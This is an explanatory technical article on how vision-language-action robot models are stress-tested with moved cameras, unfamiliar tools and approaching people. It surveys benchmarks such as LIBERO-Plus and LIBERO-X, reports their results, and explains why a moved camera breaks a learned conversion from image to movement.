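# Stress-testing vision-language-action robot models with moved cameras, unfamiliar tools and unexpected human approaches

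## What is a vision-language-action model, and when is a test outside its training distribution?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the state of the robot's joints, and outputs movements for the robot. The term dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2 (Understanding AI, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Google had taken a large language model that could also process images and trained it to output robot actions directly. In one demonstration, the robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in its robot data. Developers have hoped ever since that what a model learns from the web will help it control a robot in places where the robot has never worked.

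Many VLA models complete more than 95% of the simulated tasks on which their developers tuned them, but fail when somebody changes the scene. A stress test changes the scene on purpose, for example by moving the camera, handing the robot a tool of unfamiliar shape, or sending a person's arm into the workspace along a path that no demonstration contained. Interpreting a failure requires knowing how the model produces movements and what its training data contained.

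### From images to movements

In robotics, a policy is whatever maps observations to robot actions. When a VLA model controls a robot, the model is the policy. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a fixed starting state to success, failure or time-out.

A robot might be given the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". At the start of the episode, the policy receives this sentence, an image of the workspace from a scene camera fixed in the room, and often a second image from a wrist camera on the robot's hand. In most designs it also receives the current joint angles and gripper opening. The network converts the image patches, word fragments and joint readings into lists of numbers and processes them together in a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* compares a language model,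 which maps text to text, with a VLA, which maps text, images and robot state to a series of actions.

Designs differ in how they produce movements. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. RT-2 divides the range of possible movements into discrete steps and predicts them one after another, as if they were words. π0 instead connects a separate action transformer to the vision-language model. Its developers trained that transformer by flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several passes until they form a usable movement.

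Many models output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements predicted at once. For example, the robot might carry out the first eight movements of a sixteen-movement chunk and discard the rest. The policy then predicts another sixteen from new camera images, and the cycle repeats until the bowl is in the drawer or time runs out. The experimenter chooses how much of each chunk the robot executes. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, executed only the first action of every chunk for two of their models. The robot acts on old information between one set of images and the next, so it may not respond in time to a moving human hand, though the delay hardly matters for a bowl.

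### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the models in use

Developers usually start with a vision-language model and pretrain it on recordings from many different robots. The model is then fine-tuned on demonstrations of the few tasks that a particular user cares about. A person steers the robot through each task by remote control, and training adjusts the network until its output for each recorded image matches the recorded movement. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), businesses that use the company's models collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide which data to collect next.

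The second stage is hard to skip. Gao and colleagues tested the public version of OpenVLA, without training it on further demonstrations, in a copy of a sink scene from its pretraining data. It rarely turned a pot upright and never put a plate in the sink.

The benefit of the first stage is less clear than one might expect. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the released π0 on BridgeV2, a large public set of demonstrations, and compared it with a π0 that started from the same kind of vision-language model but had BridgeV2 as its only robot data. Across their 50 simulated tasks, the version with wide robot pretraining succeeded in 30.4% of episodes on average, and the version without it in 48.9%. This result comes from one model in one simulator, but it is a reason to be more cautious about assuming that pretraining covers whatever the fine-tuning leaves out.

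Four models recur in the robustness experiments. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and learned from public robot data. OpenVLA-OFT is a later variant, which *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested with and without a wrist camera. π0 and its successor π0.5 come from the company Physical Intelligence, which released π0.5 in 2025 with publicly downloadable weights. Construction Physics describes π0.5 as widely used, though no longer the company's most advanced model.

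*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presented a newer Physical Intelligence model in April, and since October the company has offered fine-tuning and hosted use of its latest model, which it does not name. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced on 10 November what Google DeepMind considers its most capable VLA model. Researchers who study the inner workings of models need checkpoints (saved copies of a trained network) that they can run themselves, so they work with older models. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), from September, uses π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. Most of the published evidence on robustness therefore concerns open models that are a generation or more old. A collapse measured on π0 does not show that π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2.5 would fail in the same way, but there is little public evidence that they would not.

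### LIBERO, and how close its tests lie to its training data

Most of that evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, and its designers had something else in mind. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, wanted to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not lose the earlier ones. They built 130 manipulation tasks and recorded 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

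- LIBERO-Spatial always asks for a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls stand in the scene, and only their location tells the robot which one to take.
- LIBERO-Object changes the object that the robot must pick up and place.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout and changes what the robot must do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, ten tasks out of a larger suite of 100, strings several steps together in one instruction.

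*NS-VLA* (2026) describes the usual protocol, which provides 50 demonstrations per task for training and 50 official starting states per task for testing. The simulator counts an episode as a success when all the conditions on a list hold, for example that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside it.

Liu and colleagues print the complete scene file for the drawer task, which shows most of how the 50 test states can differ from the 50 demonstrations. The bowl may start anywhere within 0.025 units of a fixed point along each axis of the table, which makes a square five centimetres wide if the unit is the metre. Its rotation does not vary. The cabinet may start anywhere in a square of 0.02 units. The file contains no mention of a camera, so the scene camera keeps the same place in every demonstration and test.

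Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, put the same observation into symbols. They write a task as $\mathcal{T} = (l, e, G)$, where $l$ is the instruction, $G$ the success rule and $e$ the environment. The environment is in turn $e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0)$: the visual surroundings such as background and lighting, the objects, and the initial arrangement of the objects. If a prime marks the test task, then in LIBERO

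$$l' = l, \qquad \mathcal{W}' = \mathcal{W}, \qquad \mathcal{O}' = \mathcal{O}, \qquad G' = G,$$

and only $R_0'$ differs from $R_0$, by a small amount. A policy can do well under these conditions by replaying a memorised movement with slight corrections. Zhou and colleagues found behaviour of just this kind when they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene. The arm still reached for the spot where the bottle used to stand, and grasped at the air.

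So a score of 95% on LIBERO measures skill only in situations close to the demonstrations. The skill is real, since the gripper has to close on the bowl and get it into the drawer, but the score doesn't show whether the model would still succeed after somebody bumped the camera.

### Out-of-distribution with respect to what?

A test condition is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a given factor if it falls outside the range that the training data covers. A factor is one property of the scene that a test varies, such as the camera's azimuth (its angle around the table), the length of a hook or the direction from which a person enters. The term OOD is meaningful only when both the factor and the training data are specified.

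A scene camera turned 30 degrees around the table is OOD in azimuth for a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO's standard demonstrations, because those demonstrations contain a single viewpoint. If another developer re-renders the same demonstrations from angles between −45 and 45 degrees and fine-tunes a checkpoint on them, 30 degrees falls within that checkpoint's training range. The test images are identical, but a drop in success would indicate a failure to generalize to a new camera angle only for the first checkpoint.

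A VLA model is also trained on two sets of robot data, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues define OOD against the fine-tuning data alone, because nobody outside Physical Intelligence can check which objects appear in π0's proprietary pretraining data, and because a user mainly wants to know whether the fine-tuned policy will cope with things absent from the user's own demonstrations. That seems the right choice for practical testing, but if a policy succeeds with an object that the fine-tuning data lacked, the experimenter cannot tell whether the policy generalised or the object was in the pretraining data.

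Models compared on the same benchmark can have different training histories. Zhou and colleagues tested four OpenVLA checkpoints, trained on different LIBERO suites, but only one π0.5 checkpoint. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes the official π0.5 checkpoint as fine-tuned on all four suites. A scene from LIBERO-Goal is therefore familiar to that checkpoint but new to an OpenVLA checkpoint trained on LIBERO-Spatial. *NS-VLA* gives every method only the first five demonstrations of each task, 200 in total instead of 2,000. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, only the π0 version was pretrained with random crops and random changes of lighting and colour, so a dimmed lamp is closer to its training data than to that of the other models.

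A robustness test has to document the checkpoint, the demonstrations it was trained on, the camera positions in those demonstrations, and any artificial changes made to the images during training. Without these details, researchers can only guess whether a test condition is out of distribution (OOD).

### Sorting the changes: the ★-Gen taxonomy

Gao and colleagues offer a vocabulary for the changes themselves, which they call ★-Gen (pronounced "star-gen"). It starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and sorts each departure from it by its effect on what goes into the policy and what should come out:

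- A change is visual if it alters the distribution of the first image of the episode.
- It is semantic if it alters the instruction.
- It is behavioural if an expert policy, one that completes the task, would have to move differently.

A change can meet more than one of these tests, and the possible combinations give seven categories. ★-Gen groups similar factors within a category into axes, for a total of 22. For example, camera pose is a factor on the Viewpoint axis, in the purely visual category. Gao and colleagues regard the seven categories as exhaustive for policies that work from images and language, but acknowledge that the grouping into axes is subjective.

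The scheme only works if the base task lies inside the training distribution. For their experiments on a real robot, Gao and colleagues recorded 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each base task and mixed them with the pretraining data for further training. During testing, they periodically compared live images with those demonstrations and moved things back when the scene had drifted.

Moving the camera is the easiest change to interpret because it alters only the image. The bowl stays in the same place relative to the robot's base, so the correct path of the hand stays the same too. If a policy fails this test, it has failed to produce the same movement from a different image.

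An unfamiliar tool changes both what the robot sees and how it must move, since a longer hook has to stop further from its target. ★-Gen classifies this as Morphed Objects, a visual and behavioural change, as long as the instruction stays the same. If the instruction has to name a different tool, the change is also semantic and belongs to the New Object axis. A test of the effect of shape should therefore keep the instruction the same.

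A person who enters mid-episode does not fit the scheme well. The person is out of view in the policy's first image, so the change is not visual by the definition, and the instruction stays the same. The correct movement does change, because the arm ought to slow down, stop or go round. Taken literally, the definitions make the entry a purely behavioural change, like a heavier object or a more slippery table. Gao and colleagues say that no single observation can reveal a change of that kind, but a later image does reveal the person, perhaps well before contact. The policy must respond to new images during execution, and none of the 22 axes covers that difficulty. The nearest is Interacting Scene, whose examples are clutter and the height of the work surface, both present from the start. The formalism would allow the initial state to include the approaching person, just off camera, but the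 categories would still not record when the person appears or how fast they move. Gao and colleagues expect others to add axes, and one for people who enter mid-episode looks like a good candidate.

Gao and colleagues measured how strongly models' scores on one axis correlated with their scores on another. Axes within the visual category correlated at 0.84 on average, and axes from different categories at 0.02. For the visual and behavioural category, which includes unfamiliar tools, the average was only 0.36. These figures are rough because they come from a handful of models, but they suggest that good results with displaced objects are weak evidence about objects of a new shape, so tool shape needs its own tests.

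### Scenarios, groups and controls

A scenario is one simulated test that specifies the task, the scene, the value of each factor, any moving objects and the success rule. A scenario group is a set of scenarios that vary one factor over stated values and hold the rest fixed. Each group includes at least one control condition, which is a scenario that lacks the suspected cause of failure but otherwise matches the scenario being tested.

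For the drawer task, a group might place the scene camera at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees from its training position, keeping the same 50 starting positions of the bowl, the same lighting and the same instruction at each angle. The episodes at 0 degrees are the control. Suppose the policy succeeds in 48 of 50 episodes there and in 9 of 50 at 30 degrees. That gap is too large to be chance, and only the camera changed, so the camera must be the cause. If the policy had succeeded in just 12 of 50 episodes at 0 degrees, the result at 30 degrees would be almost no evidence about the effect of moving the camera, and the experimenter would first have to find out why the policy usually fails from its training viewpoint.

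## Which changes do the benchmarks show to be most damaging?

Fei and colleagues made controlled comparisons of this kind for seven factors and ten models. Moving the scene camera and changing the arm's starting pose hurt performance by far the most, while new lighting and backgrounds had little effect on many of the models. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, is now commonly used to measure robustness, and papers reported scores on it throughout 2026.

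The finding holds for the changes tested. It is a weaker guide to which changes are most damaging in general, because researchers choose how far to move the camera and how much to blur the image, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

### LIBERO-Plus: seven factors, ten models

LIBERO-Plus starts from the 40 tasks of the four LIBERO suites and changes one factor at a time:

- **Camera:** the scene camera moves back, circles the scene or turns on the spot. The wrist camera keeps its normal view, which is why *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides that view from the policy altogether.
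- **Robot:** the arm starts the episode with its joints at different angles.
- **Language:** a language model rewrites the instruction.
- **Light:** the light changes colour or direction, highlights grow stronger or weaker, and shadows come or go.
- **Background:** the walls, floor or tabletop get a new texture.
- **Noise:** the images suffer blur, fog or distortion.
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object starts in a different place or orientation.

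The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each model succeeded. The last row gives the average drop from the unchanged tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Robot | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
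| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-Fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
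| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| *Average loss* | | *62* | *60* | *25* | *30* | *23* | *40* | *30* |

Moving the camera and changing the starting pose do nearly equal damage on average, but five of the ten models lose more from the camera change and the other five from the pose change. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA get images only from the scene camera, and they succeed in 4% of episodes or fewer once it moves. π0-Fast, a version of π0 that predicts movements as compressed tokens, loses 19 points when the camera moves and 61 when the starting pose changes. Half of the ten models are OpenVLA or descendants of it (RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with further training by reinforcement learning), so that family strongly influences the averages.

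Five of the ten models lose less than 15 points to changed lighting, and seven lose less than 18 to a new background. To investigate the lighting result, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black ones. Success fell almost to zero when both cameras were blacked out, but three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes when only the scene camera was. These models can therefore often complete the task using only the wrist camera, whose view is less affected by changed lighting.

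Fei and colleagues also print a second results table, in which the same models have slightly different scores. The table above covers their 14,000 candidate tasks, 2,000 per factor. The second covers the 10,030 tasks of the finished benchmark, which they produced by discarding tasks that all or nearly all models solved and balancing the rest across 21 subtypes of change. OpenVLA-OFT's score under a changed starting pose falls from 37.2% in the first table to 31.9% in the second. Some scores rise, such as π0's under changed lighting, from 79.6% to 85.0%, presumably because the balancing changed the mix of tasks.

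This filter kept about 80% of the camera candidates but only 57% of the lighting candidates and 54% of the background ones, probably because so many of the lighting and background ones were easy. A lighting score on the finished benchmark therefore comes from a harder set of changes than a random sample would give. The five difficulty levels have a similar problem, since they record how many of four particular models solved a task. Level 5 means that none of the four did, and it does not directly measure how far the camera moved.

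### Remembered positions and unread instructions

Rewriting the instruction lowers scores by only 25 points on average, the second-smallest loss in the table, and by less than 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. The rewrites are substantial; one replaces "plate" with "the flat surface used for holding food". A reader could take the small loss as a sign that the models understand language well.

Fei and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT relies on its instructions by replacing them with an empty string. Its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. They then kept the scene but changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, and changed the success rule to match. Success fell nearly to zero, and in almost every recorded case the arm fetched the object from the original task.

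A policy that ignores its instructions performs no worse when they are reworded. LIBERO makes this behavior easy to learn because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-X*, each scene typically has a single task, so the policy can identify the task from the image alone.

Still, the models seem to use the instruction when the image alone does not identify the task, so it goes too far to say that they ignore language. This is the case in LIBERO-Goal, where only the task changes, and rewording the instruction there appears to hurt a good deal. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 99.0% of the reworded LIBERO-Object tasks but only 53.2% of the reworded LIBERO-Goal tasks, even though it completes 93.9% of the Goal tasks under changed lighting. π0 shows a similar gap, with 70.0% on Object and 39.3% on Goal. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Fei and colleagues that an empty instruction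 does significant damage only on LIBERO-Long, and the Goal suite deserves a closer look than they gave it.

The benchmark's instructions are also flawed. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that the official code appends a tag naming the perturbation to the instruction for all six factors other than language, so a test with a moved camera changes the instruction as well as the image. This is harmless for a model that largely ignores the instruction, but it might lower the score of one that relies on it. Comparing that score with the score on the unchanged task would then no longer isolate the effect of the camera.

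The layout factor combines two changes, adding extra objects and moving the target's starting position. For π0, π0-Fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, extra objects lowered success only marginally, but moving the target lowered it significantly. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models have learned where the target usually is and do not recognise it as an object.

The comparison alone does not prove this. An extra object that is out of the way leaves the correct movement unchanged, whereas a displaced target requires a new one. A policy that located the bowl perfectly but could not adapt its reach would therefore show the same pattern of failures. The swapped instructions are better evidence for remembered targets, as is a LIBERO-PRO test in which the arm grasped at the air after Zhou and colleagues had removed the salad dressing. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus both vary mostly one kind of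 thing at a time, and Wang and colleagues note that high scores fall sharply under small changes in both benchmarks.

### Wrong object or failed grasp?

A success rate alone doesn't show whether a robot chose the wrong object or failed to grasp the right one. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) separates these failures with a simulated task in which the robot must grasp the one object, out of five household objects on a table, that the instruction names. The experimenters recorded whether the robot grasped the named object, whether it grasped any object, and whether its hand ended within 5 cm of the named object.

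Researchers trained SmolVLA, a small VLA model with 0.45 billion parameters, with objects placed over increasingly large areas. When each object stayed within its own region of 4 by 6 cm, about as little variation as in LIBERO, the model grasped the right object in 90% of episodes. With regions of 12 by 16 cm, success fell to 41%, though the robot's hand still ended near the right object every time. When the objects could lie anywhere on a surface of 35 by 50 cm, success fell to 2%. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help.

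In one experiment, they kept the regions small. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two only at test time, so the objects and regions were familiar and only their pairing was new. Success fell from 44% to 0%. The hand ended near the named object in 2% of episodes, down from 100%, yet the robot still grasped something in 31%. The arm had already learned to reach all five regions, so it did not fail because it couldn't make the movement. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a policy can associate an object's name with a place.

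Emukpere and colleagues also attribute the collapse under fully random placement to difficulty choosing the right object, but the evidence for this is weaker. SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of episodes even with one object on the table, so it had evidently not learned to grasp reliably across the whole table either. Their results for π0.5 (10% with the largest regions, 6% with random placement) probably understate that model's ability, since they trained only its action component and left the vision encoder frozen.

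Fang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion with INT-ACT, a suite of simulated tasks in most of which the robot has to put one object on another. They found that VLA models usually identify the right action but fail to carry it out. The better of the two π0 versions, the one without broad robot pretraining, brought its gripper close to the correct object in 89.5% of episodes and grasped it in 66.7%, but finished the task in fewer than half. Changing only the destination could shift the rate of successful grasps by up to 40 percentage points.

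Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. INT-ACT credits a policy with the right intention if the gripper passes close to the correct object at any moment, and many of its scenes contain few wrong objects to approach. When Fang and colleagues made the correct object harder to identify, the same π0 often failed to approach it. In one scene, the instruction calls a carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable while a toy rabbit stands nearby. Across tasks that combine an indirect description with a misleading object, π0 approached the correct object in 55.0% of episodes and completed the task in 14.7%. Both studies are consistent with a model that can pick the right object in a simple scene, loses track of it when the named object is not where the model expects it, and grasps unreliably in either case.

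INT-ACT also shows that rewording an instruction can substantially reduce performance. This π0 model lost 10 points when the instruction used an unusual verb, 18 when it described the object's appearance, and 24 when it told the robot what to leave alone.

INT-ACT cannot show whether camera movement is ranked correctly. Its simulator pastes the objects and robot onto a fixed background picture, which makes the camera difficult to move, and Fang and colleagues cite older studies for the effect of moving it.

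### Piling up the changes

Wang and colleagues criticise benchmarks that change one thing at a time, because a real kitchen changes in several ways at once. Their 2026 benchmark, LIBERO-X, has five levels, and each level keeps the earlier changes and adds another. Level 1 shifts the objects slightly, and Level 2 shifts them further. Level 3 rearranges them, for instance by swapping the target with another object. Level 4 alters colours, textures and sizes and introduces unseen objects, and Level 5 rewords the instruction.

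The researchers fine-tuned five models on 2,520 new demonstrations, recorded by people in virtual reality across 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Average success fell from 39.4% at Level 1 to 29.6%, 17.0%, 11.5% and 8.2% at the next four levels. The best model, π0.5, fell from 65.2% to 18.0%. The scores are low partly because of a strict time limit, which allows each episode only 1.1 times the average human time. Raising the limit improved scores until it reached about 1.3 times that average.

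Rearrangement at Level 3 causes the largest drop, 12.7 points, and rewording at Level 5 causes the smallest, 3.3 points. This appears to agree with LIBERO-Plus, but the models were succeeding in only 11.5% of episodes by Level 4, so rewording could not have removed more than 11.5 points. As a share of the remaining successes, rearrangement removed 43%, rewording 28%, and the wider shifts of Level 2 25%. Rearrangement is the most damaging by either measure, but rewording is more damaging than the wider shifts only when measured as a share. A cumulative test shows how quickly a model deteriorates, but the damage measured for each change depends on the order in which the designers added them.

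Wang and colleagues also tested an OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on the much larger LIBERO-Plus training set. It scored 0.9% at Level 1, against 29.0% for the version trained on LIBERO-X data. They attribute the gap to the variety of movements, because the LIBERO-Plus set replays LIBERO's original movements in altered scenes. That may well be part of it, but only the higher-scoring model had been trained on LIBERO-X's own scenes and tasks.

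### Why a ranking depends on the size of the change

The experiments agree that moving or rearranging task-relevant objects does more harm than adding irrelevant ones, and that changed lighting is a minor problem for the stronger models. LIBERO-Plus is the only one of these benchmarks that tests camera changes, so the evidence that they are the most damaging comes from a single benchmark, although many models have now been tested on it.

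The ranking of the factors is less certain, because it may depend on how far each one was changed. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera to as much as twice its original distance or turns it by up to 75 degrees, while the robot's joints start between 0.1 and 0.5 (presumably radians) from their usual angles. If Fei and colleagues had limited the camera to 20 degrees and allowed larger joint offsets, the starting pose might have appeared much more damaging than the camera. *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested a newer model on LIBERO-Plus, cautions that the categories differ in difficulty and composition and that comparing them does not establish a cause.

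Emukpere and colleagues found that SmolVLA succeeds in 90% of episodes when objects are confined to small regions, but in only 2% when they can be anywhere on the table. Object placement could therefore rank as one of the mildest factors or the most damaging, depending on which of these two conditions a benchmark included. The choice of subtypes within a factor also affects the result. SimpleMemVLA scores 74.2% on the noise tasks overall, but 87.8% on those with motion blur.

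The LIBERO-Plus ranking shows only which of the tested changes, at the tested sizes, lowered these models' performance most. A team whose camera is bolted to the wall and whose table is often rearranged is at more risk from layout changes than from viewpoint changes, regardless of the benchmark averages.

### Scores from the second half of 2026

LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in June 2026, still reports results for ten models whose scores fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do considerably better.

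A fair comparison has to separate models by training data. *DIVA* (2026) describes the official "zero-shot" protocol, in which a model trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and attempts each of the 10,030 variants once. The next table compares the best score among the ten original models on the finished benchmark with the highest scores in a set of papers from September to November 2026. None of these models trained on LIBERO-Plus data. Other models may have scored higher.

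| Factor | Best of the original ten (%) | Late 2026 (%) | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 65.1 | 77.2 | *Leap-VLA* (2026) |
| Robot | 46.2 | 75.7 | *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) |
| Language | 81.0 | 90.4 | *MachEmbodied-U0* |
| Light | 92.7 | 97.6 | *MachEmbodied-U0* |
| Background | 93.6 | 94.1 | *RoboSeed* |
| Noise | 79.0 | 82.6 | *Leap-VLA* |
| Layout | 74.2 | 84.5 | *MachEmbodied-U0* |
| All tasks | 69.6 | 82.5 | *MachEmbodied-U0* |

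No single model achieves all the scores in the column. Each factor has 1,076 to 1,601 tasks, each attempted once, so chance alone can move a score by two or three points. The gains for background and noise may therefore be due to chance, but the gain of almost 30 points for the starting pose is too large to be explained that way. *CIALLO* (2026) reports a score of 80.8% over all tasks under the same conditions.

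Models are still usually weakest when the camera or the robot's starting pose changes. MachEmbodied-U0 scores lowest on these two factors, at 70.2% and 75.7%, as does *JevVLA* (2026), at 76.3% and 65.6%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged six models and found 58.3% for the camera and 60.4% for the robot factor, against 95.4% for lighting. Leap-VLA is an exception, scoring 77.2% under camera changes, eight points above its overall 69.2%, so it must score lower on some other factors. A model presented as recently as June, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), still falls to 9.8% when the camera moves.

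Training on perturbed data mainly helps models cope with camera changes. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports results for the same model with and without LIBERO-Plus training data. The added data raises its camera score from 58.1% to 95.4%, but its overall score by only 5.3 points. Camera tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so the camera gain alone should have added 5.9 points, and the other six factors combined must have slipped slightly. *MemoryVLA++* (June 2026) rose from 73.1% to 82.7% overall with the extra data, although its developers chose the best of several checkpoints by their scores on the same benchmark, which inflates both figures.

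The LIBERO-Plus training set that Fei and colleagues built contains no changed starting poses or displaced targets, so a model trained on it has not been trained on all seven factors. Their retrained OpenVLA-OFT reached 92.8% on camera tasks but only 30.3% on starting poses.

Two higher totals should be treated separately from these groups. *ΔWAM* (2026) claims 87.8% after fine-tuning on "the official demonstrations", which could mean LIBERO's or LIBERO-Plus's. Its scores for individual factors include 96.2% for the starting pose, 60.9% for the camera and 58.4% for layout. With the standard number of tasks per factor, the six scores it discusses would give a total of at most 83.4%, even if it scored 100% on noise. Either its developers used a different mix of tasks or one of the figures is wrong. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reports 95.8% for an agent that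 watches a demonstration clip and locates the objects in its own camera images. That figure comes from only 30 variants from LIBERO-Long, and the paper warns against using it to rank the factors.

### Tools and people are missing

None of the seven factors in LIBERO-Plus changes a tool's shape or adds a moving person to the scene. Its distractors come from a set of 416 objects. They appear at the start of the episode and do not move on their own.

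Other benchmarks come a little closer to testing unfamiliar tools. At Level 4 of LIBERO-X, π0.5 succeeded in 7.2% of tasks with unseen objects and 28.9% of tasks with confusingly similar ones, so novelty can be a serious obstacle. Fang and colleagues included industrial tools among their unseen objects and found that grasping success depended more on the object itself than on whether it was in the training data. But their tasks only require the robot to pick up a tool and put it down on something, so it never has to identify the working end, as it would when pulling a cup closer with a hook.

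Evidence about tool use and about people comes from separate experiments, with different robots, policies and measures of failure. No benchmark has tested the same model with moved cameras, unfamiliar tools and approaching people, so there is no common ranking of the three.

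## Why does moving the camera break a trained policy, and can it be repaired?

Moving the scene camera changes the image but not the correct arm movement. The image shows where an object is relative to the camera, but most VLA models output movements relative to the robot's base. To convert between the two, a policy needs the camera extrinsics (the camera's position and orientation relative to the base), which a standard VLA model does not receive as input.

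Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, write the conversion for a single step of the hand as

$$\Delta p_{\text{base}} = R\,\Delta p_{\text{camera}},$$

where $\Delta p$ is a small displacement and $R$ is a rotation matrix that describes the camera's orientation relative to the base. The camera's position drops out, because it adds the same amount to the start and the end of the step. If every demonstration comes from one fixed camera, $R$ never changes, and training can build it into the network's weights as a constant. Turning the camera then changes $R$ but not the weights.

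A policy could in principle work out the camera's orientation from the image, since the robot's arm is usually in view. But if all the demonstrations come from one fixed camera, a policy that memorises that camera's orientation fits them just as well, so training doesn't favour one that works it out from the image.

### How far the hand would miss

Suppose the camera orbits the scene by an angle $\theta$ around a vertical axis through the scene's centre, keeping its height and distance and still pointing at the centre. An object stands at a horizontal distance $r$ from that axis. The new image of the object looks just like the image that the old camera would have taken if the object had moved by $\theta$ around the axis in the opposite direction. A policy that applies the old conversion will therefore reach for that other place. The true position and the wrong one lie on a circle of radius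 $r$, an angle $\theta$ apart, so the straight-line distance between them is

$$e = 2r\sin(\theta/2).$$

For an object 20 cm from the centre, the error is 5.2 cm at 15 degrees, 10.4 cm at 30 degrees and 24 cm at 75 degrees, the largest camera orbit in LIBERO-Plus. An error of 5 cm is enough for the gripper to close beside a mug instead of on it.

This policy is idealised. It locates objects perfectly from the old viewpoint, uses only the scene camera, handles unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, and plans its whole reach from one image. A policy that kept comparing the hand with the object in fresh images would do better. Its first move would be off by $\theta$, but if it took small steps and used a new image after each, it would still reach the object along a curved path as long as $\theta$ stayed below 90 degrees. Real policies fall somewhere between these two. They also receive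 joint readings in the robot's own coordinates, which no longer agree with the turned image.

The axis of the orbit matters as much as the angle. Li, Jiang and colleagues turned the camera around the robot's base, so $r$ in their tests is the distance from the base. A 15-degree turn around the base is a bigger disturbance than the same turn around the middle of the table, and it produces an error of 13 cm for an object 50 cm away. On RLBench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, their π0 trained on one viewpoint succeeded in about 65.3% of episodes from that viewpoint and in 6.3% after a 15-degree turn. The formula would lead us to expect a drop this large from a policy that hardly corrects itself.

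The misplaced coordinates do not seem to explain everything. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* breaks down the LIBERO-Plus camera score by type of movement for a π0.5 model that used only the scene camera and was trained on its usual viewpoint. The model succeeded in 45.7% of episodes when the camera turned by 2 to 10 degrees on the spot, 13.2% when it orbited the scene, and 1.1% when it moved straight back. Doubling the camera's distance makes an object 20 cm off-centre appear about half as far from the middle of the image, so the old conversion would place it roughly 10 cm short. That is well below the 24 cm error from the widest orbit, yet success fell further when the camera moved back. Perhaps the network also has trouble when objects and the arm appear at half their usual size.

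### What a wrist camera protects, and what it doesn't

A wrist camera moves with the hand, so moving the scene camera doesn't change how the wrist image relates to the hand's movements. If policies fail because their conversion from image to movement no longer holds, a policy with a wrist camera should lose less. The results for OpenVLA-OFT are consistent with this. It succeeds in 59.7% of LIBERO-Plus camera tasks with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one, although both versions score above 95% from the usual viewpoint. However, the wrist image also stays familiar when the scene camera moves, so this comparison cannot show whether the advantage comes from the familiar picture or the valid conversion.

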